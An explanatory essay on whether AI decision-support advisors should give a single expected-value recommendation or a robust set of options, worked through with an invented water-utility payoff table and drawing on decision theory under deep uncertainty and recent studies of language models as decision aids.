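# Robust option sets and single best answers in AI decision support

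## One answer or several: the problem and an example

An AI advisor is an AI system, often a language model with tools, that a person consults before making a decision. When asked what to do, the advisor can name one strategy, typically the one with the highest average payoff over the possible futures. It can also present an option set, which is a short list of strategies with the conditions under which each does badly. The techniques for drawing up such lists come mostly from decision making under deep uncertainty. Analysts developed this field for problems like climate policy and water supply, where consequences last for decades and nobody has a forecast that everyone trusts.

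Suppose a water utility in a growing region asks an advisor how to expand. Its treatment plant is close to capacity. Demand might stay roughly where it is because new homes use less water than old ones. It might grow steadily with the population, or it might jump because large industrial customers, such as data centers, arrive. The California Water Association's *What You Need to Know About Data Centers & Water*, a leaflet for the public, describes data centers as a growing customer segment and calls for their developers, not existing customers, to carry the risk of stranded investments, meaning plants and pipes built for demand that never comes.

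The utility has four strategies. It can build a large plant now, build a small one now, build in stages (a first part now and further parts if demand rises), or build nothing yet. The table gives the payoff of each strategy, in millions of dollars after costs, at three levels of demand. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Strategy | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
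| Build large | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Build small | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Build in stages | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | -60 |

An advisor that gives one answer might tell the manager to build small, because that has the highest expected value. An advisor that gives several might say that building in stages earns at least 60 million at any of the three levels of demand. Building small earns 15 to 20 million more than that at low or middle demand, but only 10 million if demand is high. The large plant makes sense only for a board that thinks high demand is likely and would accept 20 million if it is wrong.

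The longer reply leaves the manager with work to do. Its advantage is that the weak points are visible. *YUKTI* (2026), which describes a system for turning plain-language situations into decision models, makes the case against the bare recommendation: every number that somebody had to invent is an assumption, and a plan computed from single values for a single objective inherits all of them without any signal of how fragile it is. A manager who reads "build small" cannot tell whether the advice would survive a modest change in one probability. (With this table it would not.)

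Single recommendations from language models can also shift with wording that should make no difference. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on 2,880 prompts, drawn from 240 high-stakes situations in health care, finance, education and careers, and consumer law. The prompts framed equivalent odds as either gains or losses. The framing changed the category of the recommendation in 32.4% of complete groups of prompts, though direct reversals between yes and no were rare. Different wording could also lead an advisor to list different options, but a list with payoffs and failure conditions at least gives the reader something to check.

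### The basic terms

A strategy is a course of action open to the decision maker. It can adapt to later information, so building in stages counts as one strategy even though the utility would decide on the later stages as it goes. A scenario is one possible future for testing the strategies, in this case a level of demand. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a founding text of the field from the research institute RAND, instead uses "scenario" to mean a future combined with a strategy.

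The expected value of a strategy is its average payoff, counting each scenario in proportion to its probability. Say the advisor puts low demand at 30%, middle demand at 50% and high demand at 20%. Building small then has an expected value of

0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 71 million.

The small plant has the highest expected value, 1.5 million more than building in stages, which comes to 69.5 million. Building large comes to 56 million and waiting to 38 million. If five percentage points of probability move from low demand to high demand, building in stages becomes the better choice, at 70 million against 67.5 million for the small plant.

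Regret is the gap between what a strategy earns in a scenario and what the best strategy for that scenario would have earned:

regret(strategy, scenario) = highest payoff in that scenario − payoff of the strategy in that scenario.

Lempert and colleagues take this measure from the statistician Leonard Savage. If demand is high, the best choice is the large plant, with a payoff of 100, so the small plant has a regret of 90 and building in stages has a regret of 30. If demand is low, the best choice is to wait, also with a payoff of 100, and the large plant has a regret of 80. Regret compares a choice with the one you would have made with perfect foresight, not with a fixed standard, so a strategy that loses money in a terrible year has no regret if every other choice would have lost more.

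Robustness is how acceptably a strategy performs across many scenarios, but the term is vague until someone specifies how to measure it. Suppose the board wants at least 50 million. Building in stages reaches that in all three scenarios, the large plant and the small plant in two each, and waiting in one. Measured by regret, building in stages never falls more than 40 million short of the best choice, while every other strategy falls short by 80 million or more in at least one scenario. Building in stages does best on both measures in this table, but analysts can choose among several measures, which can rank the same strategies differently.

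Building in stages is not the best plan in any column, so an advisor that picked the best plan for the most likely level of demand would never recommend building in stages.

### Deep uncertainty

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and a utility planning decades ahead may have none that everyone accepts. Lempert and colleagues define deep uncertainty as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the model that relates the system's driving forces to each other, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, RAND's current introduction to the field, repeats this definition almost word for word.

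The utility could have all of these problems at once. Its engineers may disagree about whether higher prices will make households save water, which is a dispute about the model. Such disputes tend to appear as disagreements over figures in the table, such as whether the small plant would earn 10 million at high demand or lose 30 million. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a data center comes. And the board may be split over how many millions it is worth spending to avoid a summer of rationing.

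Plenty of ordinary uncertainty falls outside the definition. A utility with long rainfall records can put decent odds on a dry year, so averaging works well for that kind of question. Lempert and colleagues grant that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a choice where its assumptions hold. They object to using it where the probabilities have no solid basis. They argue that asking experts does not reliably fill the gap, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. They recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators what American life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, and another expected a three-hour working day. Some forecasts were good, but nobody in 1893 could have known which. The collection as a whole was worth more than any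 one essay, which is roughly the argument for testing a plan against many scenarios.

### Three reasons to show more than one option

An advisor may have one of three quite different reasons for giving a set, and the reason affects what belongs in it.

**The parties dispute the probabilities.** Lempert and colleagues expect people with a stake in the outcome to choose the probabilities that best support the position they already favor. The utility's head of construction, who wants the large plant, can put high demand at 60%, middle at 30% and low at 10%. The large plant then has the highest expected value, at 80 million against 70.5 million for building in stages. The finance director can put high demand at 20% and get the small plant. An advisor that names one best option takes a side in this dispute, possibly without anyone noticing. It could instead report where the answer changes. In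 this table, the small plant has a higher expected value than building in stages if the chance of high demand is below 20%, and a lower one if it is above 25%. Between 20% and 25%, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is split between low and middle demand. Two directors who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is above 25%.

**The advisor does not know the person's values.** If the original probabilities are settled, the small plant leads by 1.5 million, but its worst case is 10 million, compared with 60 million for building in stages. Some boards would accept that trade and others would not, and the table doesn't show what this board would choose. Not everyone wants robustness. Lempert and colleagues give the example of entrepreneurs who will risk much for great wealth, and who therefore care most about the few futures in which huge gains are possible. The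 manager may know perfectly well what the board wants, so the advisor might do more good by asking one question ("could the utility get through this period on 10 million?") than by giving a list of options. Sometimes the answer is already in writing. The California Water Association states that existing customers come first, and an advisor that has such a policy can drop some options without asking.

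**Information will arrive before the choice must be made.** For example, a data center developer may have to sign or withdraw by spring, while the board does not have to commit until summer. If the board could learn the level of demand before choosing, it would wait at low demand, build small at middle demand and build large at high demand, for payoffs of 100, 90 and 100 million. With probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the average payoff is 95 million, compared with 70 million for the best strategy chosen without knowing demand. The board could therefore gain at most 25 million by learning first, before subtracting any cost of the delay. Real information is never that complete, and a signed contract settles only part of the demand. An option set for this purpose should keep strategies that would be poor choices today, such as the large plant, and name the event that would make them good ones.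 Putting off the decision until summer is different from the strategy "wait" in the table, which means not building and loses 60 million if demand is high.

Of the three reasons to give several options, only the dispute over probabilities requires deep uncertainty; the other two can hold even when everyone accepts the same odds. If none of the three holds, a list of options mostly gives the reader more to read.

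### A robust strategy and a robust set

"Robust" can describe one strategy or a set of them, so an advisor that offers "a robust set of options" may mean that each option is robust or that the set is. Lempert and colleagues use the word for a single strategy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. Building in stages fits that description. A set is robust in another sense if, in every scenario, at least one of its members does well.

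The large plant and the small plant are both fragile, with regrets as high as 80 and 90 million. If the board keeps both as a set and chooses between them after it knows the level of demand, the largest regret falls to 20 million (at low demand, where the small plant earns 80 million and waiting would have earned 100 million). Building in stages is worse, with a largest regret of 40 million. But the set has this advantage only if the board can choose late. If the board has to sign a construction contract this month, the set offers no protection, because the board will own one of the plants and bear that plant's full risk.

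A list of robust options can also be hardly more useful than any one of them. An advisor could offer three versions of the staged plan that differ only in the size of the first part, and each might be robust by itself. But if all three need the same land for the later stages and the utility cannot get it, all three fail. So an advisor that calls its list robust should say whether each option is robust by itself or whether the reader is supposed to choose among them later.

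### Where the ideas come from

The mathematics is older than the field. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts that in 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed treating statistical problems as choices among actions, each with a possible loss. When no prior probabilities are available, he suggested making the largest expected loss as small as possible. In 1943, after a US Navy captain complained that ordnance tests continued long after the result was plain, Wald devised a test in which the statistician decides after each observation whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or continue. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) put the general theory on weaker assumptions, and a book followed in 1950, which Savage reviewed in 1951. Savage measured loss against the best action available in the same circumstances, a quantity he later called regret. He argued that a group whose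 members hold different probabilities could compromise by minimizing the largest regret, since this keeps "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" as small as possible. He thought individuals did not need the rule because an individual always has some beliefs about the odds. Savage's 1954 book supplied the standard theory of expected utility with personal probabilities, and by 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure. His argument about groups is still relevant to a board that cannot agree on the odds.

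RAND's researchers came to the subject through computer simulation. Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguished between models that consolidate knowledge in order to predict and models that serve as computational experiments when much is uncertain. A decade later, Lempert, Popper and Bankes combined such experiments with Savage's regret. They criticized the usual procedure, which they called "predict-then-act", of estimating the likelihood of each future and then picking the strategy that is best on average. They proposed starting with a candidate strategy, having a computer search large numbers of simulated futures for those in which it fails, and revising the strategy accordingly. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, argued at the World Bank for using such processes in investment planning, where deep uncertainty puts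 every supposedly optimal solution in doubt. More recently, Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, has argued that expert advice given as predictions can often undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. In the water utility example, when the manager says that the board is leaning toward the small plant, an advisor following this approach starts by looking for the conditions under which the board would regret building it.

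## Deciding whether the highest expected value is good advice

Suppose a new forecast makes the advisor more confident that demand will grow steadily. The advisor now puts the probability of low demand at 30%, middle demand at 60% and high demand at 10%. Building small then has an expected value of 79 million, compared with 70 million for building in stages, 52 million for the large plant and 48 million for waiting. Should the advisor simply tell the board to build small?

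### The case for the expected-value optimum

The simplest argument for recommending the option with the highest expected value is that good and bad luck mostly cancel out over many choices. If a water utility always chooses pumps, pipes and repair schedules this way, after hundreds of choices it will very likely have more money than any other rule would have earned it. The argument works well for small, frequent choices whose outcomes do not depend on each other. It works less well for a treatment plant, which the utility may build once in a generation.

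Savage's argument applies even to a choice made only once. It starts from rules for consistent preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out. A person should be able to compare any two options, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another rule, which Savage called the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same payoff in some event, that payoff should not affect the choice between them. For example, if two construction contracts would each lose the utility 20 million when demand is high, the board should compare them only on how they do under low and middle demand. It should make the same choice if the shared loss were 50 million.

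Savage proved that if a person's preferences follow these rules and a few more technical ones, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility. That is, there are probabilities for the events, and numbers for how good each outcome is, that reproduce every choice. But the theorem is about consistency and doesn't establish which probabilities are right, so the advisor still has to defend its 10%. A board that is convinced demand will be high and builds the large plant also obeys the axioms.

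Defenders of expected value can also attack alternatives such as robustness scores. The choice of scenarios can take the place of probabilities even when a score appears to avoid them, as Doss-Gollin (2026) shows in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a lecture for engineering students. In one example, the same dike meets the same goal in 70% of 1,000 scenarios if they cover sea-level rises from 0 to 2 meters evenly, but in 90% if they cluster between 0.3 and 0.7 meters.

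The water utility has the same problem. The small plant reaches the board's goal of 50 million at low and middle demand, and the large plant reaches it at middle and high demand, so each scores two out of three. If the advisor splits high demand into two scenarios with the same payoffs, one for data centers and one for factories, the large plant scores three out of four and the small plant two out of four. If it splits low demand instead, the small plant scores higher. Splitting doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, because copying a scenario doesn't change the worst case. But both rules depend heavily on which scenarios the table includes. They pick building in stages from the full table, but they pick the small plant if the advisor leaves out high demand, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

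This objection is correct, so an advisor that reports a robustness score should also report how it chose the scenarios. But the objection does not show that the 10% is any good.

### Reporting the switching point

Instead of defending the 10%, the advisor can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the answer. Keep low demand at 30% and call the probability of high demand *h*, which leaves 0.7 − *h* for middle demand. In millions, the expected values are

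small: 0.3 × 80 + (0.7 − *h*) × 90 + *h* × 10 = 87 − 80*h*

stages: 0.3 × 60 + (0.7 − *h*) × 75 + *h* × 70 = 70.5 − 5*h*

The two are equal when 75*h* = 16.5, so building in stages overtakes the small plant once the chance of high demand exceeds 22%.

| Chance of high demand | Build small | Build in stages | Build large | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 79 | 70 | 52 | 48 |
| 22% | 69.4 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 36 |
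| 40% | 55 | 68.5 | 64 | 18 |
| 50% | 47 | 68 | 68 | 8 |
| 60% | 39 | 67.5 | 72 | -2 |

So the advisor could write: "If low demand has a 30% chance, build small if you think the chance of high demand is below 22%, and build in stages if you think it is between 22% and 50%. The large plant is best only above 50%." It could add that each extra percentage point in the chance of high demand costs the small plant 0.8 million and the staged plan 0.05 million. The board would learn more from this than from the name of the best option, and it takes no longer to read. The same advice can also support a single answer, because if no credible forecast puts the chance of high demand above 15%, the board can build small without worrying much about the exact figure.

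### When nobody trusts the odds

In Savage's theory, whether a 10% probability comes from decades of records or from a guess should not affect the choice, but it matters to most people. The economist Ellsberg's 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You draw one ball. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or if it is black? Would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

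Many people choose red in the first pair of bets and "black or yellow" in the second, the bets with known odds. This violates the sure-thing principle, because within each pair the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. No probabilities fit these choices, because preferring red implies that black is less likely than red, while preferring "black or yellow" implies that black is more likely. Maximin and minimax regret can't explain the pattern, since the bets in each pair have the same worst payoff and the same largest regret. Ellsberg found that some thoughtful people, including Savage, stuck to their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms. He called the missing factor ambiguity, meaning that information about the odds is scarce, unreliable or conflicting.

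It is less clear that people *should* avoid ambiguity. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2023) reports an experiment in which ambiguity could raise the chance of winning but not lower it. Subjects won $3 if two balls drawn from an urn had the same color, with the first ball put back before the second draw. One urn had 50 red and 50 blue balls, which gives a 50% chance of winning. The other had an unknown mix, which gives at least 50% (with 60 red and 40 blue, for instance, the chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%). About half of the 708 American subjects still preferred the urn with the known mix (the share is 55% in the paper's abstract and 45% in its introduction). Subjects were willing to pay 8.5% more for it. An advisor that followed this preference would sometimes recommend an option that can't be better than the alternative and may well be worse.

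A better reason for caution is that people disagree about the odds and the advisor cannot tell who is right. Doss-Gollin's *Deep Uncertainty* recounts how climate researchers had this argument in the early 2000s. In 2000 Lempert argued that a policy optimal for one set of guesses is brittle and will not win over people who guess differently. Two years later Stephen Schneider criticized the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for publishing emissions scenarios without probabilities, because readers would supply their own or seize on the most extreme scenario. He calculated that the chance of more than 3.5°C of warming by 2100 was anywhere from under 25% to nearly 40%, depending on the assumptions.

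A range like that can be enough for a decision if all of it lies on one side of the switching point. If the utility's experts put the probability of high demand between 10% and 40%, their range includes the switching point, and the board needs either a better forecast or another way to choose.

### Losses that cannot be undone

The long-run argument assumes that the utility will still be around to make the next decision. If a strategy carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy, a utility that takes that risk ten times has only about a 35% chance of surviving, however high the average payoff.

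The small plant's 10 million at high demand could mean a disappointing decade or a default on the utility's bonds. Regret is the wrong measure here. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if we learned that nothing could have prevented it, although nobody's choice would then carry any regret. They argue for a fixed threshold when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. An advisor can apply one by asking the board which outcomes the utility could not survive, and then leaving out any strategy with a real chance of leading to one.

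### The optimizer's curse

The 79 million may also be too high because it is the highest of four estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, on average, even if none of the individual estimates is biased.

Take two strategies that are both really worth 70 million. The advisor's estimate of each is either 10 million too high or 10 million too low, with equal chances, and the two errors are independent. There are four equally likely results:

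| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 60 | 80 | 80 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |

The higher estimate averages 75 million, so the board will on average expect 5 million more than it gets.

The problem gets worse with more options. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces the figures for options that are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It would be about two with thirty options, which a language model can generate in a minute.

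Real differences between the options reduce the average disappointment, but less than the original paper reported. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the average disappointment in this case as 0.54 standard deviations, replacing the figure of 0.22 that resulted from an error in their simulation. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. If the two estimates in the table always erred in the same direction, the higher one would average 70 million, as it should. A mistake about the price of concrete, for instance, would affect all the building strategies in much the same way.

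The small plant may still be the right choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, emphasizes that the problem is the estimate of value, which is too optimistic. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate remains the best bet.

The ranking can change when some estimates are shakier than others. The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to mix each estimate with a prior expectation, and to lean more on the prior when the estimate is noisier. Say comparable projects are worth 60 million on average, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The estimate for the small plant has a standard error of 20 million, because it depends on a guess about data centers, and the one for building in stages has a standard error of 5 million. If everything is normally distributed, the weight on an estimate is 10² / (10² + error²),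 which is 0.2 for the small plant and 0.8 for building in stages:

small: 60 + 0.2 × (79 − 60) = 63.8 million

stages: 60 + 0.8 × (70 − 60) = 68 million

Building in stages is now ahead. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get these distributions, and under deep uncertainty there may be no good source. Switching to a robustness score does not avoid the optimizer's curse, because the scores are also estimates, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high.

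### Robust satisficing

Some researchers would choose the option that is good enough in the widest range of circumstances over the one with the highest expected value. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) proposed this rule, called robust satisficing, as the standard of rational choice when maximizing utility may be self-deceptive.

Mogensen and Thorstad examine a version that still uses probabilities. The advisor considers all the probability distributions that the evidence allows and picks the strategy whose expected value meets a goal under the largest share of them. Suppose low demand has a 30% chance and the evidence allows a chance of high demand from 10% to 40%. With a goal of 65 million, building in stages meets the goal across that whole range, but the small plant meets it only if the chance of high demand is at most 27.5%. With a goal of 50 million,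 the small plant, the large plant and building in stages all meet the goal across the range, so the rule can't choose between them. With a goal of 75 million, the rule picks the small plant, because it meets the goal if the chance of high demand is at most 15% and no other strategy ever does. This cautious rule can therefore recommend a bold strategy if the board sets an ambitious goal.

The motivation from decision theory is that a policy that is best on the advisor's best guess may be terrible under other distributions that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad think other rules for such cases use too little of the evidence. One rule permits any option that is best under at least one distribution, and another ranks options by the least favorable distribution alone. Under either rule, a single extreme distribution can determine the result.

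Instead of looking for a strategy that is good enough, the advisor could pick the one that is best under the largest share of distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad answer this proposal with an analogy to voting, in which each distribution is a voter. Picking the strategy that is most often best is like plurality voting, where similar candidates split the vote. In the range from 10% to 40%, building in stages is best above 22%, which is 60% of the range, and the small plant is best in the other 40%. If the advisor lists two nearly identical staged plans, each slightly ahead in half of the region where staging is best, then each is best in 30% of the range and the small plant wins with 40%. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, where voters can back everyone they find acceptable, so both staged plans pass and neither hurts the other. This is a serious advantage when a language model writes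 the list, since it can easily produce five versions of one idea.

The advantage depends on a fixed goal, such as 65 million. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" by regret, which changes with the list of options. As a hypothetical example, the utility could also sell some of its water rights, which would earn 200 million at low demand, earn nothing at middle demand and lose 100 million at high demand. With this option added, the largest regret would be 140 million for building in stages and 120 million for the small plant, so the minimax regret choice would switch to the small plant. Yet selling the rights would have the largest regret of all the options, at 200 million.

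The hidden-probabilities objection also arises at this level, and Mogensen and Thorstad take it seriously. To say that staging is best in 60% of the range, the advisor has to count every percentage point equally, which looks like a probability distribution over probability distributions. If it is one, the board can average over it, arrive at a 25% chance of high demand and go back to maximizing expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad tentatively reply that if the evidence supports only the range as a whole, no single distribution in it is the correct one, so the weights don't measure how likely each is to be correct. They are unsure this will persuade people, and they concede that a rule that counts scenarios is harder to defend, because exactly one scenario will come true.

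The voting argument shows only that approval voting beats plurality voting in this respect, not that it is the best system available. We also have no long-run track record to settle the matter, because the results of these decisions take decades to appear.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian, who puts a probability on every uncertain event and updates it with evidence, can say that none of this requires a new rule. The calculations above took averages of dollars, but expected utility theory averages utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives Bernoulli's example from 1738, in which a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance at 20,000, but a pauper could not. An extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many, which is enough to make people cautious.

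Suppose the water utility's board values a payoff by its logarithm, so that every doubling is equally valuable. At the advisor's probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, the small plant and building in stages are then each worth about as much to the board as a certain 69.7 million. The lead of 9 million shrinks to less than 0.1 million, and the switching point drops from 22% to about 10%. If the board uses the square root instead, which is less risk-averse, the switching point is about 16%. (Both calculations treat the payoff as all the money the utility has; a utility with large reserves should be less cautious.) So ordinary risk aversion can do much of what people want from a robustness rule. The advisor had already used sensitivity analysis, the other half of the Bayesian reply, to find the switching point.

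The reply has limits. Risk aversion cannot explain Ellsberg's urn, where every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so the shape of the utility curve makes no difference. Sensitivity analysis shows the probability at which the best option changes, but it does not settle what the board should do if the credible range includes that probability. The usual Bayesian advice is to act on the best guess. If that is 25%, the middle of the range from 10% to 40%, building in stages has the higher expected value, at 69.25 million against 67 million. It is also the cautious choice, because it gives up 9 million in expected value if the chance is really 10%, while building small gives up 13.5 million if the chance is really 40%. If the best guess is 15%, the two approaches give different answers. The small plant then has the higher expected value, at 75 million against 69.75 million, but building in stages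 is still the cautious choice, so the board has to decide whether it trusts the guess enough to act on it.

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a philosophy paper, sensibly suggests that the right decision may well be the one with the highest expected utility, but that calculating expected utilities isn't necessarily the best way to find it. Under deep uncertainty, a full probability model can be very expensive, and consultants often refuse to build one because they could not rely on it. Robustness methods are then practical shortcuts that often lead to good decisions, though the paper adds that they are too slow and costly for low-stakes decisions.

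### One answer or a set: a checklist

An advisor can decide how to reply by asking five questions.

1. **Does one strategy win throughout?** Find the best strategy at each end of the credible range. Expected values change in a straight line as probability moves from middle to high demand, so a strategy that is best at both ends is also best in between. If there is one, and its worst case is tolerable, recommend it.
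2. **How far apart are the credible probabilities?** A wide spread matters only if it includes a switching point. If high demand could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the board should see both the small plant and building in stages, along with the figure of 22%.
3. **How much is at stake?** For a replacement pump, a wrong choice costs less than the meeting to discuss it, so name one. For the plant, a wrong choice could cost the utility 9 million or more in expected value, which justifies a longer answer.
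4. **Can the decision maker reverse the choice?** If so, one recommendation and a date to review it will usually do. If not, show the worst case of each serious option, even when one option has a clear lead on average.
5. **How much time is there?** When a main has burst, the operator needs one instruction, however high the stakes. A board with several months can use a set, and can spend some of that time finding out which side of 22% it is on.

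## Framing the decision and drawing up strategies and scenarios with a language model

An advisor can't recommend a strategy nobody has listed or warn about a future nobody has thought of. The water utility's payoff table starts from four strategies and three levels of demand, and every rule for choosing takes those lists as given. A language model can draw up lists like these in seconds, but they often look more varied than they are, and better prompting fixes only part of the problem.

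### The XLRM frame

Analysts at RAND begin by sorting a decision into four parts, together with the people involved. The measures (M) are the standards for judging a decision, and the levers (L) are the actions that the decision makers can take. The uncertain factors (X) might keep those actions from meeting the objectives. The relationships (R) connect everything mathematically, usually in one or more computer models. For the water utility, the result might look like this:

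| Part | For the water utility |
| --- | --- |
| X: uncertain factors | Water use per home; whether data centers come; river flows in dry years; construction costs; access to land for later stages |
| L: levers | Size and timing of the plant; water prices; leak repair; connection terms for large customers |
| R: relationships | How population, prices and industry determine demand; how demand and capacity determine sales and shortages |
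| M: measures | Payoff in millions of dollars after costs; days of rationing; the average household bill |

RAND's *Water Utility Framework* has a similar list of uncertainties for the utility in Colorado Springs, covering demand, hydrology, and the risks to imported water and infrastructure.

A strategy is a combination of levers, and a scenario gives each uncertain factor a value. The matrix makes it easier to see what the payoff table leaves out. The table varies only demand, uses only one measure, and lists twelve payoffs without showing the relationships behind them. It also includes no dry years, which is hard to notice from the payoffs alone.

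Each dispute also has a place in the matrix, with disagreements about the model under R, those about the odds under X, and those about how to value the outcomes under M.

### From people's accounts to a simulation

Stakeholders describe their problems in ordinary language, and modelers usually need a lot of time to turn those descriptions into a simulation. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) wrote four prompts that let a language model write the first draft. A person checks the output after each prompt and asks for corrections.

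1. The first prompt contains the stakeholders' description and asks for the parts of a simulation: what describes the state of the system, what the decision maker controls, how one state leads to the next, what the objectives are, and which quantities are random, constant or deeply uncertain.
2. The second asks how different stakeholders would see the problem. It requests separate objectives for them, with no weighted total.
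3. The third combines these views into one simulation, where each party treats the others' decisions as outside inputs.
4. The fourth asks for Python code that takes a set of decisions and uncertain values and returns the result for each objective. Existing software can then run that code across many futures.

The second step could change the water utility's problem considerably. A data center developer that checks water prices before choosing a site is a party with its own decision, so demand would partly depend on what the utility does.

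Pei and colleagues tested the prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, a fast model from December 2025, on two hypothetical problems. In one, a town earns money from activities that pollute a lake. The pollution *X* changes from year to year according to

*X*(next year) = *X* + *a* + *X*^*q* / (1 + *X*^*q*) − *bX* + *ε*,

where *a* is the town's pollution, *ε* is natural inflow, *b* is the rate at which the lake cleans itself, and the fraction is pollution that the lake recycles. Above a threshold, recycling outpaces cleaning and the damage is irreversible. ChatGPT at first treated this threshold as a constant. It actually depends on *b* and *q*, which are both deeply uncertain. With *q* = 2, the threshold is 0.54 if *b* is 0.42, but only 0.33 if *b* is 0.30. A simulation with a fixed threshold would therefore have missed some of the futures in which the lake collapses. One correction fixed the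 mistake. The code needed more help, with an average of 2.5 rounds of correction, and in one run it calculated the threshold wrongly and drew the natural inflows from a faulty distribution.

The other problem concerned a wind-power producer's revenue in an electricity market, and the researchers tried it with a full description and a brief one. ChatGPT identified all eight deeply uncertain quantities on the first attempt from the full description, but it found none from the brief one. The first step took an average of 4.5 rounds of correction with the brief description, compared with 0.8 with the full one. A manager's first message to an advisor will probably be more like the brief description.

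These results are encouraging evidence that a model can transcribe a description of a decision, but little evidence that it can discover what the description leaves out. An output passed if it agreed with a description the researchers had already written. When ChatGPT suggested that some of the constants might shift over the long term, the researchers counted this as an error and had it removed. They also avoided the slower "Thinking" version of the model because it kept adding components nobody had specified. Those additions could be the most useful part of the output for a utility that wants to know what it has overlooked. The second prompt can ask a model to come up with stakeholders, but in the experiments the researchers named the two perspectives themselves.

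A language model can also turn text into an influence diagram, which shows decisions, uncertain events and values as shapes connected by arrows. In the water utility's diagram, arrows would run from "data centers" to "demand" and from "demand" and "plant size" to "payoff". An arrow from "developer signs contract" to "plant size" would mean that the board will know whether the developer has signed before it chooses the plant size.

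The workflow in *LAMDA* (short for "Large Language Model as Decision Analyst") prompts a model for the elements of such a diagram, checks them, and regenerates any that fail. On a new set of typical decision problems, it led to better decisions than a language model alone or one told to reason step by step. The researchers also applied it to discussions among disease control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. A conference version of *LAMDA* describes an extension that combines opinions from several sources. The method is for decisions under risk, where probabilities are available, so a board that disputes the odds can use the diagram's arrows but should be suspicious of any probabilities attached to them.

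Language models seem to need human help with the measures too. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025) summarizes a study in which generative AI proposed viable objectives for organizations, but their overall quality fell short unless people intervened.

### Lists that look varied

Suppose the manager asks for ten ways to expand and gets ten versions of a plant, including a modular plant, a phased plant, a plant with a private partner, and a plant with smart sensors. All ten lose money if demand stays low.

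The most detailed comparison of the diversity of ideas from people and from a language model is by Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) for ten fitness products each, one at a time. They then sorted every idea by area of fitness, psychological need and product form, which allows 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89.

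The narrowness arose because the model's sessions tended to begin with similar ideas. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. For the newer GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was 4.2, and the lowest possible score is 3. Within a single list, each further idea added about one new category on average, for both people and GPT-4o. So one list from an AI advisor may be no narrower than one colleague's list, but a utility loses variety when it replaces a workshop of ten people with ten queries to the same model.

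Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern for questions with many correct answers. They tested ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, and six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the latest from December 2025. Each model answered 36 prompts about well-known people in six professions, 100 times per prompt. Together, the ten models named only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. The paper's mathematical examples are closer to choosing a strategy than these lists are, because a different proof is a different way of reaching the same goal. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models repeatedly gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs.

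### Built-in favorites

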